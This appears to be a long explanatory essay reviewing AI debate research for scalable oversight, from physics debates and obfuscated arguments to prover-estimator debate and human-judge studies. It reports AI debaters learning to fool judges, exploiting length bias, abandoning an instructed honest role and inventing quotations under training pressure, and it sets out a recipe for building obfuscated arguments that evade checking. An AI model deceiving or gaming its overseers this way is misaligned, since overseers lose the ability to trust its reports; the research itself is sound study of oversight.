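Kenton and colleagues studied this more systematically, again with only AI judges. Their debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their four judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every kind of task, but results were mixed when debate was compared with having the judge answer directly. On text questions in mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge, where no information was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did better without debate.

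The researchers gave most weight to the two judges of middling capability, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger debater to learn from. One of the two middle judges showed a small gain and the other had a result that could be due to chance. The models are now several generations old.

The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker here too. More persuasive debaters made the judge slightly more accurate when an article was hidden, with no clear pattern otherwise. Choosing the best of four drafts raised a debater's rating without making the judge noticeably more accurate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which used AI judges on TruthfulQA, found that results improved with the judge's general ability, but that debaters gained no advantage from being more capable.

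Even in tasks designed to hide an article from the judge, every judge that Kenton and colleagues tested did best when given the article to read. If a dispute depends on a ten-page document, a leader should probably read it before arranging a debate.

The same researchers also asked what happens when the AI system picks its own side. They went back through their debates and labelled one debater in each the protagonist. This was the debater whose assigned answer matched what the model would have said if asked directly. The other debater had to oppose that answer. They compared these "open debates" with open consultancy.

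When the model's answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often in open debate than in open consultancy. When it was right, they did somewhat worse in open debate, because the opponent sometimes talked them out of a correct answer. Overall, judges were more accurate in open consultancy when an article was hidden, and about equally accurate in the two formats when nothing was hidden. The overall comparison depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 88% of the time, open debate has to raise accuracy on wrong answers by more than seven percentage points to make up for each point it loses on right ones.

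### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* returns to the case where nothing is hidden from the judge, using AI models from 2025 and 2026 and again no human judges. One model solves a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and may agree or disagree with it. A weaker model from the same developer then decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, so no model has to defend an answer it would reject.

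*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems and reported plain accuracy. Debate made the judge significantly more accurate in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. The largest gains came on the puzzles, where Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. In the other three combinations, any difference could have been due to chance. These results are better than those of 2024 and show that debate can help an AI judge that sees the same material as the debaters.

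The researchers suggest that a judge gains from debate only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. In the original five combinations, a review of the transcripts found that judges who gained from debate worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which did not gain on programming problems, worked through the problem in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in at most 31% with one, when it seems to have relied on the critic for the answer.

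But those figures cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show much about what a judge does when the critic is wrong. Elasky and colleagues later looked at this for three judges. For the strongest, recall (roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly) fell from 88% when the critic was right to 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop must come from difficulty, since problems the critic gets wrong are probably hard for the judge too. The researchers still suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges "rubber stamping" a critic who is usually right.

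A leader could gain in the same way by deferring to a critic who knows more. The leader would be right more often without understanding the dispute any better, but would be wrong whenever the critic was, which is when debate was supposed to help.

A commenter on the June update objected that the procedure "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", since a critic who may agree is not really an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. Their results are evidence for getting a second opinion from a capable critic, but only indirect evidence for having two AI systems debate each other.

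### What happens when models train to win

Picking the best of sixteen drafts selects mildly for persuasiveness, and training can select for it much more strongly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, tested such training on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. One copy of a model wrote a solution and another copy criticized it, and each was rewarded for convincing the judge.

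At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, against 72.6% for a model trained without one and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The critic helped more later in training, when it kept accuracy close to its peak, whereas the accuracy of the model without a critic fell as it learned to fool the judge. This stability matters to developers who have no answer key, because they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

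In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but they left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Khan and colleagues had found the same weakness in their AI judges and had also set strict word limits. The DeepMind researchers think debate training will lead to this kind of trickery unless something restrains the debaters.

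The researchers had also instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Late in training it rarely did, because confirming a solution meant losing. When they weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge tended to believe them even though it could see the solution. So experiments that selected among drafts or trained debaters fairly lightly on hidden stories support the claim that persuasion favours truth, but the claim may not hold under stronger pressure on a judge who doesn't check.

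*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) responds to this danger by replacing competitive debate with a method in which AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. This method raised judge accuracy by 12.9% on average.

### What verified quotations do for the judge

Khan and colleagues measured the value of quotations by showing an AI judge only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding the arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate, because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. The researchers kept the arguments anyway, since it is unnatural to ask a person to judge a bare list of quotations.

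They did not repeat this test with people, but their human judges seem to have used debates in a similar way. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. When judges picked the wrong answer in a debate, the most common cause, in 67% of cases, was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

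When quotations are verified, the judge doesn't have to decide whether a debater is inventing evidence. The judge has no such check in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), where two models argue about an image that the judge cannot see. An eloquent model can lead the judge to a false conclusion by describing things that aren't in the image.

The check does not detect quotations that mislead out of context. Outside fiction, a genuine quotation may also be false, because a source such as an intelligence report can be wrong. A story determines what happens in it, so a genuine quotation from its narrator is usually true.

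Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rely on evidence the judge can trust, such as quotations from reliable sources, experimental data in physics or simulations in mathematics. They leave open whether debate would work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature, or when a model has learned something it cannot trace to any source.

Some of a leader's questions are matters of record, such as what a treaty requires, how much a ministry spent or whether a sanctions law exempts medicine, and an assistant can look up each passage that a debater cites. But if two AI systems debated a forecast, such as how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture, the assistant could confirm only that the opinion polls they quoted were real. Those polls would not show what people will do after a foreign army removes their president, so the leader would have to rely on the debaters' arguments to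 get from the polls to a forecast. Adding arguments to the quotations made the AI judge less accurate.

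## Physics debates and the obfuscated-arguments problem

A team at OpenAI led by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates about physics puzzles in 2019 and 2020. The judge could read the whole question, and the debaters' only advantage was that they understood physics, so they had to win by explaining. In debates about a hidden story, one side can often win by quoting the right passage. The team never found rules that made the physics debates reliable. It did find that a debater can defend a false answer with an argument so long that even an expert opponent cannot find the mistake in it. Later theory has only partly solved this problem.

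### The experiments

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a good grasp of physical concepts. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level go down, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

People who understood the physics debated before judges who did not. One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the purpose by imagining an employer who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. This employer will get lazy and incorrect answers. The team wanted debate rules under which the physicist would earn more by being right.

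At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and Mechanical Turk workers judged the debates from transcripts. The researchers planned to compare these judges with people who had read nothing or only a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when these judges spent about an hour on one.

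The team then dropped the statistical comparisons and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. A small but significant gain over a baseline would not have been enough, because the researchers wanted to see honesty have a systematic advantage. The project therefore produced a detailed account of how debates go wrong, but no accuracy figure to compare with the 84% that Michael and colleagues later reported.

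The researchers also chose questions that debaters could answer because they understood the problem. A question about slinkies (coiled toy springs) caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater has seen that something happens but can't explain it. Some of what a country specialist knows is probably of this kind.

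### Evasion and ambiguity

In the free-form debates, honest debaters often could not get a direct answer from their opponents. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent asked what "varying" meant and replied with a new question. Dishonest debaters also kept repeating the most appealing part of their case, and judges lost track of which objections remained unanswered. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true statements, so the honest debater ended up attacking that breakdown instead of explaining the physics.

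To address this, the team made the debates recursive. In each round, each side supports its position with two to four short claims and objects to the other side's claims. Debaters may concede or contest each objection, and one contested objection becomes the topic of the next round. This continues until the dispute is narrow. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so a debater gains nothing by changing the subject.

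Each side had only 250 characters for a position and the claims behind it, which made ambiguity a serious problem. In one puzzle, an iceberg with air trapped inside it floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The dishonest debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked, and explaining the switch to a judge took more space than the rules allowed.

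Cross-examination was meant to prevent this. The honest debater asks copies of the opponent what "the iceberg" refers to. The copies have access to the debate only up to the point where the opponent made the original statement, so they can't tailor their definitions to the attack that followed. If the copies all give the same definition, the honest debater attacks the step that this definition makes false; otherwise, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

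Human debaters, unlike AI systems, are not easy to copy, so the team let a debater rewind the debate after a surprising answer. It also designed a version in which a teammate who has seen only the early rounds answers the question.

A smaller example shows how the rules work together. The dishonest debater says that there are nine prime numbers up to 20 (there are eight), and recursion narrows this down to a claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the claim is false because the only such prime is 7. Cross-examination forces the dishonest debater to choose one meaning before the honest debater decides what to attack.

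In theory, when debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, where the proof of a correct "yes" may be exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues thought it helped in practice too.

By the end of 2020 the team had added several more rules, including one for probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever comes closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team therefore used a proper scoring rule, the kind Michael and colleagues later applied to judges.

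The team also began screening judges, because workers from another recruitment site had been inattentive or had reasoned poorly. It accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

One problem remained despite all these rules. An early example came from a debate about two pipes squirting water, in which Barnes played both sides. Barnes was confident that, without friction, both pipes had to squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side relied on Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This suggested that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther. Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but could not identify the faulty step.

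Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the general problem in December 2020. An obfuscated argument meets the following conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

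A true conclusion can also depend on a long argument in which almost every step must hold, and a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater might reply that an expert would have found any mistake by now. If the judge accepts this, the opponent's failure to find one counts in the argument's favour. Obfuscation is a problem only if the honest debater also can't make this reply convincingly, perhaps because it is untrue or because they know it only from long experience with similar problems.

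An honest argument and an obfuscated one look much the same to the judge, who sees a complicated argument that one expert trusts and another thinks has a flaw somewhere. A liar can block any long argument for the truth if judges side with the doubter, and can win with a long argument for a falsehood if they side with the defender.

Even the person who writes an obfuscated argument doesn't know where its flaw is, which makes it different from a cleverly hidden trick. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives an example of such a trick. Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, drafted state laws containing a few key phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed these laws did not notice the phrases, but Moses knew where they were, and an equally skilled lawyer working against him could have found them, so debate should work well in such a case.

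### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for constructing an obfuscated argument. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has many false assumptions with which to support the answer.

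Formal logic shows how this process can hide a single error. Let F be a false statement, and let A be the statement that a coin nobody has looked at landed heads. The debater claims both A and "if A, then F". An if-statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the coin landed heads, A is true and the if-statement is false, and if it landed tails, the reverse holds. Either way, exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody can tell which without looking at the coin.

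The debater can split each of these claims again by introducing a suitable new unknown. A true claim then splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

The recipe asks for subclaims that sound honest because a judge would immediately see that a coin has nothing to do with physics. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, one could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree with the answer at the top and supporting claims below. Near the top, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no easier way to find it than to look at every claim.

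Their honest arguments looked similar. They drew two partial trees for true answers, each with about 30 claims and less than half filled in. The debaters hardly disagreed about the claims at the ends of the branches, where the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably an unrealistic requirement.

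This evidence has limits. The arguments came from one small group of people. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in them and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes and Christiano also say it is less clear how much obfuscation helps in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many easier tactics.

### The RSA-2048 illustration

The problem is easiest to see with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. The debaters disagree about whether it has any smaller prime factors. The honest debater runs a standard test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X.

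At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Someone who could always tell which range contained a factor could factor RSA-2048 by narrowing the range until only the factor was left. The illustration therefore relies on factoring being hard. If the debaters had a fast way to factor large numbers, the honest one could point to the false claim.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a careful judge. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind the test is much easier than factoring, so if the opponent has found no mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. They saw no equally simple way to discredit the physics arguments.

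*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests another response. The honest debater multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of the opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently says no when the honest debater chose a prime in that range, the opponent was bluffing about RSA-2048 too. The method does not work in general, because for some problems it is too hard to create a similar one with a known answer.

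### What checking a few steps can achieve

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and the judge has time to check 50. If exactly one step is wrong and the judge chooses steps at random, the chance of finding it is 50/1,000, or 5%. Now suppose the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the argument is sound and that it has one flaw, checks 50 steps and finds nothing wrong. A sound argument always passes this check, and a flawed one passes it 95% of the time. The probability that the argument is sound is now

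(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The check has moved the odds from even to about 51 to 49 in favour of the argument. To become 90% sure, the judge would have to check 889 of the 1,000 steps.

But if the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 of the steps were wrong, fifty random checks would find a wrong step more than 99% of the time.

An honest debater can beat random checking only by knowing where to look for the flaw. In the debate about the pipes, Barnes rejected the conclusion because it would allow perpetual motion, but this didn't help locate the error in the Bernoulli argument. The honest side can tell the judge about perpetual motion, but the judge then has to compare two complete arguments about an unfamiliar subject. Barnes and colleagues doubt that this will work as the subjects get harder, and wanted the outcome to depend on one very small claim instead.

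### Why limited debaters weaken the 2018 guarantee

In the 2018 example of counting primes, Bob could always tell which half-count was false because both debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues considered a version in which their computing power is limited. Suppose both debaters know the true total from some other source but can otherwise only estimate the count for a large range. Alice states a total that is 16 too high and spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about 8 too high. Bob knows the total is wrong but has to guess which half to challenge. If Alice's estimates are good, each split roughly halves the number of errors in the part Bob chooses. After ten splits, there is only about a 2% chance that his part still contains an error, so the judge will almost certainly end up checking a correct count.

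Barnes and Christiano express the loss in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters can use only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA (Merlin-Arthur), which is similar to NP except that the checker may use random numbers and may occasionally be wrong. In MA, someone has to be able to write down the whole proof, whereas the 2018 result meant that a judge could trust an argument exponentially larger than anything the debaters wrote down.

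The researchers had hoped that an expert's shortcuts would make up for limited computing power and lead to the right part of a huge argument. But experts often know things through concepts and instincts built up over years, and an argument that a layperson can follow step by step may look nothing like the expert's own reasoning. When it does not, the expert's shortcuts are little help in finding a flaw.

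The judge's reading time is much less of an obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits (zeros and ones) of a debate a judge must inspect. In their basic method, Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For a computation of a million simple logic operations, the judge needs about 23 bits, 20 to identify the step Bob named and 3 to check it. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

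The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds a flawed step if there is one. The researchers list the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. In the argument with 1,000 steps, Bob could identify the flawed step in ten bits, but he doesn't know which step it is.

### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply to the problem changes who has to find the mistake. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed it in 2025, and *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced it to other safety researchers. The main theorem in the first version contained an error, which three other researchers found and fixed by changing the definition of stability. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected proof.

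Alice is the prover, who defends an answer, and Bob is the estimator, who only has to state probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely it is that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim down into subclaims.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims.
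4. A rule fixed in advance turns these into a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction that Alice predicted, Alice gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses points.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim from step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judgment about a simple claim replaces Bob's new probabilities.

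Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but says that they can't all be true, so the answer doesn't follow. If the subclaims are simple enough for the judge to assess, Alice can pick one and say that Bob's probability is too low. She gains 0.1 points if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" works no better, so Bob can resist the argument without finding its flaw.

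### Stable and unstable arguments

This arrangement gives Bob a new way to cheat. When Alice's answer is right, Bob can express a little unjustified doubt about each of many subclaims. If the answer depends on all of them, these small doubts add up to a large doubt about the answer, but Alice gains very little by exposing any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for the honest prover only when the argument is stable.

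Their definition uses a number ρ (rho). Take the correct answers to the subclaims, and suppose that random errors change each of them with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way in which the errors could occur together,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means that small doubts about the subclaims can't produce a large doubt about the conclusion.

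As a small example of a stable argument, suppose nine studies all find that a drug works, and the conclusion holds if at least five are right. Each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, and five must be wrong at once to overturn the conclusion. Even if errors always came in groups of five, this could happen at most 9% of the time (9 × 5% ÷ 5), so ρ is 1.8. If the errors were independent, it would happen less than once in 20,000 cases.

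An argument with nine steps, each with the same 5% chance of being wrong, is different if every step must hold. If no two errors ever occur together, the argument fails 45% of the time, so ρ is 9. If errors are independent, it fails 37% of the time. Each step is as reliable as each of the studies was, but the argument is much weaker because a single error makes it fail.

The paper's own example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. About a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a majority of 50 papers out of 99. One mistaken paper would reverse that majority, so an opponent would have to check all 50. Here ρ is 50, and for the argument with 1,000 steps it is 1,000.

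### What the proofs guarantee

If Alice, the honest prover, can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up and has a way of breaking the question down that is stable throughout, she earns at least a certain positive amount on average, however capable Bob is. A dishonest Bob must eventually either give an inconsistent probability or face the human judgment. Because the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, his loss at that point outweighs anything he gained earlier.

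The guarantee for an honest estimator doesn't require a stable argument. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy, needing somewhat more computing power than Alice's, that keeps Alice's average earnings close to the honest amount times the share of questions Alice answers correctly. Alice therefore earns less by giving false answers, even when supporting them with obfuscated arguments. The computing power Bob needs grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round, so each claim has to be broken into only a few subclaims.

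These results concern what training would reward, but they don't guarantee that a judge will be right in any particular debate, because the earnings are averages over many questions. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Constructing it by the proof's method would require the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

Li and colleagues published a simpler method in October 2026. After Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, she loses if Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using odds calculated from the structure of the argument. He never needs to know whether a subclaim is true. For example, if Alice falsely says that a majority of papers support a claim and reports the share as two thirds, at least a sixth of all the papers must be false examples.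 A paper picked at random from Alice's two thirds therefore has at least a one in four chance of being a false example.

The chance of catching Alice shrinks with each further level of argument. With three levels and a ρ of 4, the chance is at least 1 in 64 per debate, so about 300 debates would catch a false answer 99% of the time. That many may be acceptable for training an AI system, but it is a lot for a leader who has one decision to make.

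The new guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy regardless of what the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts on individual questions. A method that makes no further assumptions about human judgment will therefore be just as limited by unstable arguments.

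### True claims without a stable argument

A mathematical proof is usually unstable because one false step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical claims to proof-checking software and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. The honest trees from 2020 suggest that some physics answers may also lack a stable argument that a layperson can follow. An experienced specialist's judgment may lack one too, if explaining it to an outsider takes a long series of steps. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification short enough or robust enough to check.

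A debater needs only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist. The honest physics debaters may have missed stable arguments, such as those that combine several independent reasons for the same answer.

If every usable argument is unstable, an honest Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety and say it is necessary because their method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. So the original problem remains for unstable arguments, although a liar can no longer benefit from it. But outside training, rejecting a claim is not always the safe choice. If an adviser correctly warns that a fragile chain of events would lead to war, a leader who dismisses the warning may be worse off.

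### Experiments since 2020

No later experiment with human judges appears to have been able to detect obfuscation. In the online discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". The debates about stories were also poorly suited to detecting it, because their arguments were short and a debater who has read the story can usually look for the passage that contradicts a false claim. A proper test would need questions with long arguments, expert debaters who know the right answer independently of those arguments, and dishonest debaters who have practised obfuscation.

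There is little evidence about how prover-estimator debate works in practice, even from experiments without human judges. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play both roles on QuALITY questions, with larger models in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and training did not reliably improve its probabilities. The prover hardly changed its behaviour and often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, and their debates were too shallow to produce the long chains of claims in which it arises.

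## Judges with strong or mistaken prior beliefs

People who ask for advice on a political question usually have an opinion already. The judges in the story debates had none, because they had never read the stories. Two research groups have since run debates for judges who began with a belief about the subject. In the first experiment, the judges had firm views on COVID-19 but got most of the questions right before hearing any argument. In the second, more than half of the people who judged debates alone started with the wrong answer, although they weren't very sure of it. In both experiments, judges became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing a single consultant. Neither group tested many people who firmly believed something false, which may be the most dangerous starting point for a leader.

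### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. The claims included a false one, that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients, and a true one, that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Each claim had to contain facts that reliable sources could settle, and the wrong answer had to be plausible to a non-expert.

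The researchers surveyed 650 users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and picked 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics, defined here as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The AI model GPT-4o matched the judges with claims related to the survey questions they had answered.

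A judge first marked a claim as true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of argument from either one AI consultant or two AI debaters, the judge answered again. The advisers, also GPT-4o, could cite web pages. The researchers supplied both reliable pages and misinformation, so that an adviser defending a false claim had something to cite. Judges could not read the sources, so a genuine quotation was weaker evidence here than in the story debates.

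After 448 debates, judges' accuracy had risen from 63.2% to 70.1%. After 448 consultancies, it had slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After a consultancy, judges would have scored better by saying 50% every time. Even after a debate, a judge who gave the same answers but always claimed 70% confidence would have scored 0.21. Judges' confidence therefore did little to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

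### Gains over the starting point and gaps between procedures

According to the paper's abstract, debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and moved sceptics who had misjudged claims towards accurate views by 4.7 points. These figures are the final gaps between debate and consultancy, not gains over what the judges believed beforehand. Averaged over the debate sessions, the gap is 10.1 points, with final scores of 70.1% for debate and 60.0% for consultancy. Judges in debates gained only 6.9 points on their own starting accuracy.

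After debates, mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate, so both groups must have been right roughly 70% of the time. The gaps between debate and consultancy then imply that after consultancies the mainstream judges were right only about 55% of the time and the sceptics about 65%. Debate looks especially good for mainstream judges largely because they did so badly with a lone consultant. This contrast between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The sceptics' 4.7-point gap also doesn't show how many of them changed their minds for the better.

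A simple calculation puts the true gap between the two procedures between 4 and 16 points. That range is too narrow because the calculation treats every session as independent, when each judge took part in several.

The choice of judges is a bigger problem. All 68 judged consultancies first. The researchers then selected 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore better and more practised. Their accuracy before hearing any arguments was only slightly higher (63.2% against 61.4%), so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19. But that accuracy doesn't measure skill at weighing arguments, so some of the advantage credited to debate may be due to the judges' skill and practice.

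It's also unclear how often the judges' views led them towards a wrong answer. One claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, and another was that flight led bats to evolve defences against viruses. Someone who distrusts vaccines has no obvious reason to prefer either answer to these. Sceptical views aren't necessarily wrong either, since whether the virus came from a laboratory is still in dispute. Judges started out right on more than 60% of the claims, which suggests that many didn't involve their strongest convictions.

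In an early version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, only AI judges assessed a second set of claims, about climate change. The final version, from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports human judgments on both subjects and leaves the COVID-19 figures unchanged. It gives debate's advantage over consultancy as 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10 comes from COVID-19, so the advantage on climate claims was presumably about 4. The effect may be considerably smaller on subjects other than COVID-19.

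### Mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues wanted to see whether debate works when confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks, is weaker. Because familiarity with a subject affects this bias, they chose subjects on which most people have only weak beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, mirror life and pictures of black holes.

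Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether humans have developed supersonic aircraft. The researchers called people with the true general belief "grounded" and those with the false one "erroneous". The participant then chose between two specific statements on the same topic. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided that supersonic passenger flight wasn't viable.

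In the debate about this pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 opened by saying that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other copy, which wrote its opening statement without seeing the first one's, argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The rules required each debater to argue in line with the matching general belief, so the dishonest debater had to cast doubt on the whole technology. A dishonest debater who was free to accept Concorde and misstate only the American policy might have been more convincing, and the judges might then have been less accurate.

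About 690 people took part through Prolific, and the researchers kept answers from 507, excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people, while accuracy stayed roughly the same among 80 others who saw a consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

People who started with the false general belief improved the most. Their accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate, while the grounded group's rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. But more than half of the first group still chose the false statement afterwards.

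People also became more confident, whether or not they had become more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Consultancy had a similar effect in the COVID-19 experiment, where it made judges' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. The two studies were quite different, so their agreement is worth taking seriously, though people would be right to trust an adviser who was wrong less often than these consultants.

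### How much of the rise was wavering

The debate judges' accuracy started below 50%, so it could have risen even if the debates had taught them nothing. If every judge had forgotten their first answer and tossed a coin, accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. A smaller rise could have occurred if the arguments had only unsettled some judges and made them guess again.

Before the debate, 38 of the 92 people were right and 54 were wrong. Afterward, 19 had switched to the true statement and 4 had switched away from it, leaving 53 right. Because more people started out wrong, some net gain would be expected even if the 23 people had switched regardless of the truth. In that case, 13 or 14 of them would have started out wrong and 9 or 10 right, for a net gain of about 4 people instead of 15.

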